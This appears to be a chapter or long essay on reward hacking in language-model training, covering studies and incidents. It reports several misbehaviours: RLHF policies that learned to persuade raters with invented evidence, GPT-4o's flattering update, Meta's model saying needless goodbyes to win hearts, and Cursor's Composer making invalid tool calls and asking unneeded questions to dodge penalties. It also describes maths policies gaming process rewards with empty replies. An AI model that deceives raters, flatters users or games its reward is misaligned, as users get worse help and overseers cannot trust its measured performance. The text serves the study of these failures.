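Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement with the user, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tested. They contrast this with automatic checks of correctness. A proof checker that favours agreement has a faulty specification, which someone can repair, whereas a reward model that does so may be an accurate model of its raters, in which case fitting their preferences more closely won't help.

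### Raters with a few minutes to decide

Paid raters can also mistake a convincing answer for a correct one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of the reward. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote programs meant to pass a set of tests, with an average of about 34 tests per problem.

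Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy, built on Llama-2-7B, against one of two reward models. The general one was trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The task-specific one was trained on human judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters typically tried two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This reward predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater's verdict did.

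After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience judged answers from before and after, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements. The table gives the results. The approximate accuracy figures come from a later critique, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

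| Task and reward | Correct answers | Answers raters approved | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | About 52% before, 50% after | Up 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | Little change | Up 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | About 35% before, little change | Up 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

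The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained policy's answers, worse than chance. The raters hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on those from before training.

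The trained policy's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. Its wrong programs were harder to read and avoided the obvious mistakes that raters looked for. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full test suite but passed every test the rater wrote. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the rater's first test.

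The programming result also shows how outcome checks can fail. The policy couldn't use persuasion to pass the two easy tests, but the tests weren't independent of the raters because they missed the same errors. Training the policy to pass them therefore also made it better at getting errors past the raters.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness, using the answer key for reading and all the tests for programming. Accuracy rose on both tasks, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the approval-based rewards. On the reading questions, raters often chose "unsure" because this training had not improved the explanations.

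### How much of the effect came from missing information

Chandna and colleagues dispute the reading results. Carroll, one of the three, also co-led the study with simulated users, so at least one of them accepts that policies exploit feedback. They inspected the original code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages. Usually, neither the policy nor the reward model had the information to tell which answer was right, so the main way left to earn more reward was to argue more plausibly. When they replicated the original setup, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

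They then reran the general reward model's experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave both the policy and the reward model the whole passage, and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no answer key in the reward. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline must have depended partly on the older model or other details of the setup.

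Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming task. The programming experiment has milder versions of the same flaw. Its code cut off about a third of the problems, and its limit on answer length may have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read. The original study's first author defended withholding the passages from the reward model by noting that human judges in earlier work had lacked them too. The critics reply that those judges had other help in judging whether an argument was true.

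The critics are right that this is a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters, since a competent developer would let the reward model read the passage. They also accept the general point, and training on user ratings has confirmed it in live products, such as the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The two sets of results are consistent if the difference comes from the information the reward is based on. The policy learned to read when the reward model had access to the evidence, and learned at best to persuade when it didn't. A developer can supply the evidence for questions about a passage, but the evidence for advice about the future doesn't exist yet when the rater judges it.

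### Rating the advice after seeing the result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting feedback after the outcome has occurred, or at least after a simulation has produced it. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user talks to the policy and decides what to do, a language model called the world model simulates the result, and the user gives feedback only afterwards.

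The main test simulated an online shop. The policy could see a table listing the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer, who could not see the table, needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the policy about it. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and supplied the simulated result. In the partial hindsight version, the customer learned little after the purchase beyond whether the product had the required feature.

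Liang and colleagues also calculated the customer's true utility, which they used to measure the results, not as a reward. Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product they buy lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best choice scores 1.

They trained Llama-2-7B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and, separately, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, the policy generates new responses throughout training. DPO learns from a fixed collection of preferred and rejected responses. The table shows average satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and average true utility.

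| Method and timing of feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, before the result | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, after a result simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, after a result simulated by the policy's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, before the result | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, after a result simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, PPO produced almost perfectly satisfied customers but a true utility of −0.71. Since no outcome is worse than −1, at least 71% of those customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Hindsight feedback lowered satisfaction by more than half a point but raised average utility to 0.18, still far from the maximum of 1. PPO with immediate feedback also did more harm than DPO, which suggests that generating new responses during training helps a policy find what pleases the customer.

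A study with 200 people produced a similar pattern. Participants asked a chatbot about products, received answers that Liang and colleagues had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after those who bought learned whether the product met their requirement. The policy in this study was Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO.

| Measure | Policy trained on immediate feedback | Policy trained on hindsight feedback |
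|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the point when a live product would normally collect a thumbs-up. The difference appeared only after the purchase. Participants were shopping for imaginary goods to meet an assigned requirement, so the difference may not be the same size for real customers, but the simulation predicted its direction.

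### Whether hindsight is an independent check

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model is safe to use, because its errors don't depend on what the policy tells the customer. This is true as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. A claim that a television has 8K resolution can then persuade the customer without changing the simulated television, so in this respect hindsight resembles an outcome check.

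The policy can still benefit from errors that it doesn't cause. If the world model always predicts that a certain brand of laptop will last ten years, the policy can earn reward by recommending that brand to everyone. Such errors are especially hard to notice when the same model simulates the result and gives the rating, as Llama-3.1-70B did in the main experiment. The shop limited the problem by keeping the facts in a table, but there is no such table for advice about careers or medical treatment.

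The reward is also still a rating from someone who has read the conversation, so it can reflect only what that person gets to see. In a case reported by Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two suitable models, at $950 and $770. The policy trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and could confirm that the racks were adjustable, but had no way of knowing about the cheaper one. The true utility was 0.81 instead of 1, a modest loss compared with buying a machine that lacked the racks. Still, the policy could now gain from withholding information, where previously it had gained from lying. Showing the customer the facts about all three products would remove that incentive. Partial hindsight is therefore best regarded as a better-informed rating that includes a limited outcome check.

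The delay also has to be long enough. Liang and colleagues consider a user whose utility adds up over time, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. They prove that if the user sees the first N steps of the result, the unseen remainder can shift a comparison between two policies by at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.9, this limit is 31% after 10 steps and about 1% after 40. With γ = 0.99, it is still 66% after 40 steps. Hindsight is therefore most reassuring when the important consequences come early, as when a television turns out to have the wrong resolution.

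A short delay before feedback can even reinforce bad advice. Williams and colleagues simulated conversations about risky actions in which the user sometimes acted before giving the later ratings. The transplant patient reported that skipping the medication had felt liberating, but this report came too early to include any organ rejection.

Some users also don't recognise a bad result when they see one. Among the Claude users that Sharma and colleagues studied, people who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the chatbot often regretted it at once, and some complained that the words didn't sound like them. A later rating would have reflected their regret. Other users had adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot confirmed, and had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most of them still believed the theories. If asked to rate the conversation again after a month,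 they would probably give it another thumbs-up, because the advice had also changed how they interpreted what happened next.

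## Two products trained on live user feedback: ChatGPT and Cursor's Composer

OpenAI and Cursor have both trained products on real users' reactions, and both later reported that this had reinforced behaviour they didn't want. ChatGPT's users mostly react to the text of a reply. Programmers who use Composer, Cursor's coding agent, also have to work with the code it writes, so their reactions can partly reflect how well the code works.

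### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

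OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

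OpenAI has not published its formula for combining signals, but if it adds them together, as in the algebra tutor's weighted sum, even a small addition can have this effect. The ranking of replies would change first on prompts where the primary signal scores the candid reply only slightly higher.

OpenAI has not described the primary signal either, but it was almost certainly not an outcome check. Checking replies against an answer key would reward a flattering correct reply as much as a plain one, and most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. For example, one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A signal that discouraged such replies must have come from judging the replies themselves, presumably with a reward model or a judge. In this episode, then, one judgement of the reply outweighed another, which doesn't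 show how well an outcome check would have held up.

### Why the tests before release didn't stop it

OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that the users who tried the new version liked it. These measures were not independent of the new reward, since a reply that got an undeserved thumbs-up in training would also get one in the A/B test.

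Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the version known internally as HH had won the A/B tests and that users were more likely to come back to it daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to continue the conversation and validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

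OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some updates. These steps change how the company evaluates models and decides whether to release them. Its first statement also promised to change the reward by giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help only with faults that users eventually notice.

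OpenAI's account is good evidence that the release process missed a serious fault, because the company had little reason to invent one. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since OpenAI changed several things at once and has not reported a training run that left out only the ratings. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the teams investigating HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged, so the new ratings signal probably amplified an existing tendency.

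Later models flatter users less, by OpenAI's measurements. In targeted tests, 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, compared with under 6% of GPT-5's, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. Some users disliked the change and found GPT-5 cold, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

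### The same kind of reward with a control group

A test at Meta isolated the effect of a similar reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so they trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned live users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

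| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score, compared with weight 0 | – | −4% | −16% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the largest weight learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in several replies in a row. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

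The model with the most obvious reward hacking scored highest in the live test. The extra hearts may not have come from the needless goodbyes, because the model had also become more cheerful, and the largest gains were in role play, relationship support and companionship. But the total number of hearts did not reveal the problem, which Han and colleagues identified by reading replies. They regard the middle setting as a reasonable compromise.

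Training also rewarded helpfulness and safety, but each reward had its own set of prompts. A pointless goodbye could therefore not be penalized as unhelpful on the prompts used to train for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest counting the predicted heart only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. This would be a gated reward, but the gate would be a reward model instead of an outcome check.

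### How Cursor turns reactions into reward

Cursor first used live training for Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above 25%, so Tab should show nothing when p is lower.

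The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement came from not showing suggestions that users would have rejected. Cursor wanted this because bad suggestions distract programmers. A similar incentive to avoid risk later caused problems in Composer.

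Composer can read a whole codebase, edit files and run commands. Cursor first trains it on simulated coding tasks. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice in this stage. Cursor also leaves out GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards here, because that division magnifies small differences between equally correct solutions.

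*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a further stage that uses real sessions. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) from user interactions, and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights and tests the new version, including on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' work. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

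Jackson and colleagues argue that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, and that training on real sessions avoids the errors of a simulated user. They report these A/B results for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

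Both measures of quality improved, and because this was an A/B test, the difference is more than a trend over time. But Cursor gives no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates, so it is unclear how much a 2.28% change matters. The shorter delay could also explain some of the fall in complaints. And the comparison doesn't include a model trained for as long on simulated tasks alone, so it can't show that live feedback works better than simulated tasks.

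### Invalid tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. A discarded example produces no update, so training never reinforced invalid calls directly. But it did make failed attempts with valid calls less likely, which shifted probability to other responses, presumably including invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. It doesn't say how it discovered the problem.

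The other exploit involved clarifying questions, which Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so a reply without an edit couldn't lose reward for bad code. Composer began asking questions when an edit was risky. The reward function didn't penalise asking too many, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the editing rate stabilised.

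Testing each new version against the last may miss a gradual shift of this kind. If every version edited 1% less often than the one before, no single comparison would look alarming, but the editing rate would fall by about 11% in 12 versions, or two and a half days. Plotting the rate over time would show the decline, if the developer has thought to track it.

### Do real users make cheating harder to get away with?

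Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step between the user's action and the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and won't tolerate it. They add that if the reward accurately reflects what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

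That last point is true by definition, and both of Cursor's exploits arose because the condition failed. A user who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had thrown the example away, so the annoyance never affected the reward. Users who were asked unnecessary questions may have answered them without complaint. Cursor explains how it found only one of the two exploits, and it credits monitoring. Developers can also use monitoring in a simulation, as Cursor did when it used automated monitoring to find Composer 2.5's exploits on synthetic coding tasks.

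Training on real user sessions removes one opportunity to cheat, because there is no simulation for the model to detect. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks it doesn't use in production. Users can also reject a program that passes a fixed set of tests but doesn't do what they need.

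ChatGPT's users objected to the April update within days, but they did so through public complaints after the full release. The earlier A/B test had favored the update. People may notice a fault without expressing it through the signal that the developer rewards. At Meta, heart reactions rose even as goodbyes became more common. Live use is therefore a good way to discover hacks that annoy people, provided someone reads the complaints, but it offers little protection against hacks that users enjoy or can't see.

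*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, argues similarly to Cursor that direct user feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking compared with a reward model. In its A/B test, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, against 0.54% with the reward model. But watch time is a measure of engagement, and a recommender that had learned to exploit its viewers could also raise it.

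### An edit that persists is partly an outcome

Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor tracks the share of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. This measure is more informative than a thumbs-up because removing or rewriting an edit takes effort, and a programmer often does it after running the code. Cursor also uses a language model to read users' replies. A pasted error report suggests that the agent failed, and a request for the next feature suggests that it succeeded. Both measures can reflect whether the program worked, but only as far as the user knows.

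Because persistence is a rate per edit, a policy can raise it by attempting fewer risky edits. Suppose an agent receives 80 easy requests, where users keep 90% of its edits, and 20 risky ones, where they keep 40%. If it attempts all of them, users keep 80 edits out of 100. If it answers half the risky requests with a question instead, users keep 76 out of 90. The rate rises from 80% to 84%, although the agent has done less useful work. A developer therefore needs to count completed requests too.

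Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a five-hour training cycle leaves little time to wait longer, but problems in code often take longer to appear. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. Among the lines that somebody later changed, the median time to the change was about 40 days. These lines had already passed review, so the delay may be shorter for edits that a user has only just received. Rahman and colleagues stress that a change doesn't imply a defect, since programmers also revise good code to add features.

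Faulty code can persist as well. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic code checkers on 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) made with AI assistants. Of the issues that these commits introduced and the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. Most concerned style and maintainability, and when the researchers manually checked 99 reported issues, about one in seven were not real. But some were serious, such as one in the web-scraping project Firecrawl, where the agent Devin passed along a variable it had never defined. This would crash the program whenever that code ran. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it, so a persistence check after an hour, or even a month, would have counted the edit as a success.

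Even with months of data, the result can depend on how researchers measure persistence. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) made 22 comparisons of Devin's code with human code across projects. When they treated every line as independent, 15 showed programmers changing Devin's code sooner. When they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only 3 did. Cursor reports its 2.28% without the details needed for such a comparison, including the interval and whether a trivial change to an edit counts against it.

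Cursor expects its feedback to improve as agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. Users will react less often, but each reaction will concern a complete piece of work. A user can try out a finished feature, which is closer to an outcome check than reacting to a single edit. An error like Firecrawl's would still earn full reward unless the user happened to run that part of the code.

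## Mathematics with step-by-step grades and answers for one problem in ten

In mathematics, researchers can withhold answers from training and still use them to measure what the policy has learned. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) did this to compare three sources of reward: grades for each step of a solution, an answer key, and a mixture of the two in which the key covered a tenth of the problems. The mixture, part of a method they call PURE, produced their best model. But two other runs that had answers for the same share of problems collapsed.

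### How the steps earned reward

A process reward model reads a problem and the solution so far, then scores the latest step. Cheng and colleagues made theirs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics. They trained it to give positive scores to correct steps and negative scores to wrong ones, using PRM800K, a dataset of solutions in which people had marked individual steps as right or wrong. It scored 57.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first error in a solution. That was one point above the best earlier result they cite, but the model still made many mistakes.

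The policy trained on about 8,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Some runs used only process rewards, and others used only a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In the mixed runs, a random tenth of the problems had answers, and a correct answer to one of these earned 1 on top of the process reward. The total was a weighted sum, so a wrong answer did not cancel the process reward. On the other 7,200 or so problems, the process reward was the only reward. Because the problems with answers were chosen at random, the policy had no obvious way to distinguish them from the rest.

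### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

The training program converts step scores into credit, which determines how much an update raises or lowers the probability of each step. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the sum of all rewards from that point on, because an early action can make later rewards possible. Cheng and colleagues instead use the lowest step score, arguing that one bad step is enough to ruin a solution. The worst step and every step before it get that score as credit, and later steps get none. Other researchers had already used the lowest step score to pick the best of several finished solutions.

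Suppose, with invented scores, that a solution announces a sensible plan, makes an error in the calculation and then states a wrong answer.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum rule | Credit under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | +0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Faulty calculation | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Wrong answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sum rule makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. A policy can earn even more by planning and never calculating, since three planning steps earn 2.7. Under the minimum rule, three planning steps earn 0.9, the same as one, and a later error counts against the plan that led to it.

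In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation. They multiply each score r_i by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, then add up the results as usual:

r_i* = r_i × e^(−r_i/T) / (sum of e^(−r_j/T) over all steps j)

With T = 0.1, the value used in training, the three credits in the example become −0.49, −0.49 and −0.01. The paper also shows a real solution with three steps of planning and six of working. The sum rule gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave every step of the working a negative credit. The minimum rule lowered the probability of all nine steps, and lowered it most at the first error.

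Averaging the scores would also stop long solutions from collecting unlimited reward, but it would leave an incentive to pad them, because an extra step that scores above the average raises it. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted redundant steps into solutions without changing the answers. This raised the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used process reward model, by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases.

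### What a tenth of the answers achieved

Cheng and colleagues tested the trained policies on five sets of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved after training with the minimum rule. The last column leaves out the AMC23 set, which has only 40 problems.

| Training | Average of all five | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
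| Process reward only | 49.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Answer check only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Process reward, with answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

The 49.3 appears to be an error, because the five scores behind it average 48.3, the same as the answer check's average. The mixed run's five-point lead comes almost entirely from nine more correct answers on AMC23. But on two other base models, the mixed run beat both alternatives by at least two points, and it still leads when AMC23 is left out. Cheng and colleagues give no margins of error, so the evidence for a small advantage is reasonable but not strong.

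The training curves are better evidence for the value of the answers. Under the minimum rule, the policy with process rewards reached a given accuracy on the MATH-500 test in about 30% of the steps it took with the answer check. Without any answers, however, the policy began to hack the process reward at step 270, and the reward kept rising while correctness fell sharply. Hacking occurred in every run with process rewards alone. With answers for a tenth of the problems, training was about as stable as with answers for all of them.

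The result for process rewards alone also relied on an answer key. Cheng and colleagues saved the policy every 50 steps and reported the best saved version. A developer without answers could not have identified that version, and selecting by process reward would have led them to a later one that had learned to exploit the reward.

Auditing a tenth of the problems is much less than the earlier calculation required for a flattering policy and a bonus of the same size, probably because the process reward and the answer key mostly agreed here. Under the minimum rule, a sound solution scores almost as well as the best exploit, so a small extra reward can make the sound solution the better choice.

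### Three ways to earn process reward without solving the problem

The first exploit was to write reasoning steps without solving the problem. Asked to add three trigonometric fractions, the policy wrote seven neatly headed steps about which identities might help. The last step was to add up the results, but there were none because the policy had never put in the numbers. The sum rule encourages this behaviour in the three-step example.

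In another exploit, the policy wrote the whole solution as one giant step. The program that prepared solutions for scoring treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. The incentive came from the baseline, the amount that training subtracts to compare a response with others for the same problem. One version subtracted the other responses' average step score at every step, so a ten-step solution lost this amount ten times and a one-step solution only once. In one example, the policy misplaced a corner of a triangle and got a length of √545 instead of 30, in a single step. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem by calculating the baseline per token instead of per step. An answer key alone would not have prevented the exploit, since a giant step can still contain a correct answer.

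The most common exploit under process rewards alone was an irrelevant or empty reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The process reward model scores each step using only what comes before it, so the score can't reflect whether a solution follows. A polite remark scores well because it contains no mathematical error. The minimum rule doesn't prevent this, because a reply with one harmless step has no bad step to lower its score. Cheng and colleagues consider this exploit inevitable with process reward models of this type unless some other signal rewards a correct answer.

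Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found much the same with a different process reward model. They trained a small policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, and used the lowest step score as the only reward. Within 100 steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence promising to solve it step by step.

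When Tiwari and colleagues applied a second process reward model to the last step only, the policy produced elaborate but wrong solutions. The reward passed 0.8 while accuracy never rose above 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, they reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward, which had risen from 0.25 to 0.64 during training, fell to 0.47, so wording accounted for 43% of the increase. AIME problems were far too hard for this policy, so it had few ways to raise its reward by solving them correctly. Hacking might have taken longer to develop on problems that the policy could sometimes solve.

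### Two collapses with answers in the reward

Under the sum rule, training collapsed at step 25 whether or not a tenth of the problems had answers. By step 80, both policies averaged about 30 on the five tests, below the untrained model's 39.5.

The three-step example suggests why the answers didn't help. A correct answer earned 1 on a tenth of the problems, or 0.1 per problem on average, while an extra planning step earned 0.9 on every problem. The answer reward would have had to be nine times as large to match even one such step. Under the minimum rule, extra planning earns nothing, so the answer reward has much less to outweigh.

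The other collapse occurred under the minimum rule. Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a mixed run with Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. For 360 steps, the answer check rejected the longest and most repetitive responses. At step 361, some responses that passed the check also began to repeat themselves or hit the length limit. By step 365, rewards and accuracy were falling sharply.

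The answer check covers only the final answer, so a response can pass even if it is mostly repetition. The process reward model didn't penalise repetition either, because its training data contained no examples of it. Since both sources of reward missed the same fault, the check was not independent in this respect.

Cheng and colleagues tried giving a reward of 0 to correct responses that a program had flagged as repetitive. This helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the program couldn't detect. The failed remedy leaves some doubt about their view that these responses caused the collapse, since the repetition may have been an early symptom of it. Their evidence about the weight of the process reward is only suggestive, because they describe a single run with doubled rewards. Their comparison between the sum and the minimum gives much clearer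 evidence.

The stable run and the run that failed at step 25 had the same process reward model and the same share of answers. They differed in the rule for assigning credit, and therefore in how much reward the policy could gain from an exploit. A developer who adds a few answers to a process reward therefore also needs to limit how much the policy can gain on problems without answers.

Checking the outcome of every task can fail in the same way. The video-editing agents in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* received an outcome reward on every task, plus a process reward with a fixed weight of 0.5. They made so many tool calls that 44.1% of attempts ran out of budget, compared with 0.3% when the outcome was the only reward. They also scored lower overall, 0.334 against 0.413. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 raised the score to 0.447, which suggests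 process rewards were useful early in training and harmful later.

### Letting the answer decide

Later methods for mathematics give the answer check priority by design. The simplest uses a gated reward, but Verma points out in *What Broke & Why* that this provides no signal when almost every attempt fails.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) fills this gap with process scores. It uses only the answer check when a group contains both right and wrong responses, and switches to process scores when every response is wrong. It adds up the later step scores, which Cheng and colleagues advise against, but compares each total with the group's average. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's scores on MATH-500 after training.

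| Source of reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 39.8% |
| Step scores multiplied together, on every problem | 14.2% |
| Same, only when every response is wrong | 39.6% |
| Later step scores added up, on every problem | 34.0% |
| Same, only when every response is wrong (VeriGate) | 41.6% |

Restricting the process scores prevented most of the damage, whichever way the scores were combined. Including the process scores helped only slightly, and Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that uses only the answer check, did better still at 44.4%. With a 7B model, the answer check alone reached 61.7% and VeriGate reached 62.3%.

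The process scores also had more influence than the rule might suggest. Before training, the 1.5B model got every sampled response wrong on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, and on these the process scores alone determined the update. In one comparison, both VeriGate and training on process scores alone produced correct answers less than 2% of the time. A second process reward model, not used in training, rated VeriGate's steps much higher, at 0.14 against 0.03, so the steps may have improved even though the answers had not.

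*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses process scores on every problem but adjusts those of wrong responses. Its method, PROGRS, subtracts the average process score of the wrong responses in a group from each wrong response's score, and leaves the scores of correct responses unchanged. In one case, a fluent but wrong solution scored 0.736 and the average was 0.643, so its bonus shrank to 0.093.

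With eight responses per problem, PROGRS raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 74.9% on MATH-500. Training on answers alone reached 68.4% with eight responses per problem and 69.7% with sixteen. Using the process scores without the subtraction lowered accuracy to 67.8%, below both answer-only results. On AMC23, PROGRS scored 59.0%, against 52.0% for answers alone with sixteen responses. Results for a 7B model were mixed. PROGRS scored higher than one of the answer-only runs on MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%) but lower on AMC23 (57.0% against 66.0%).

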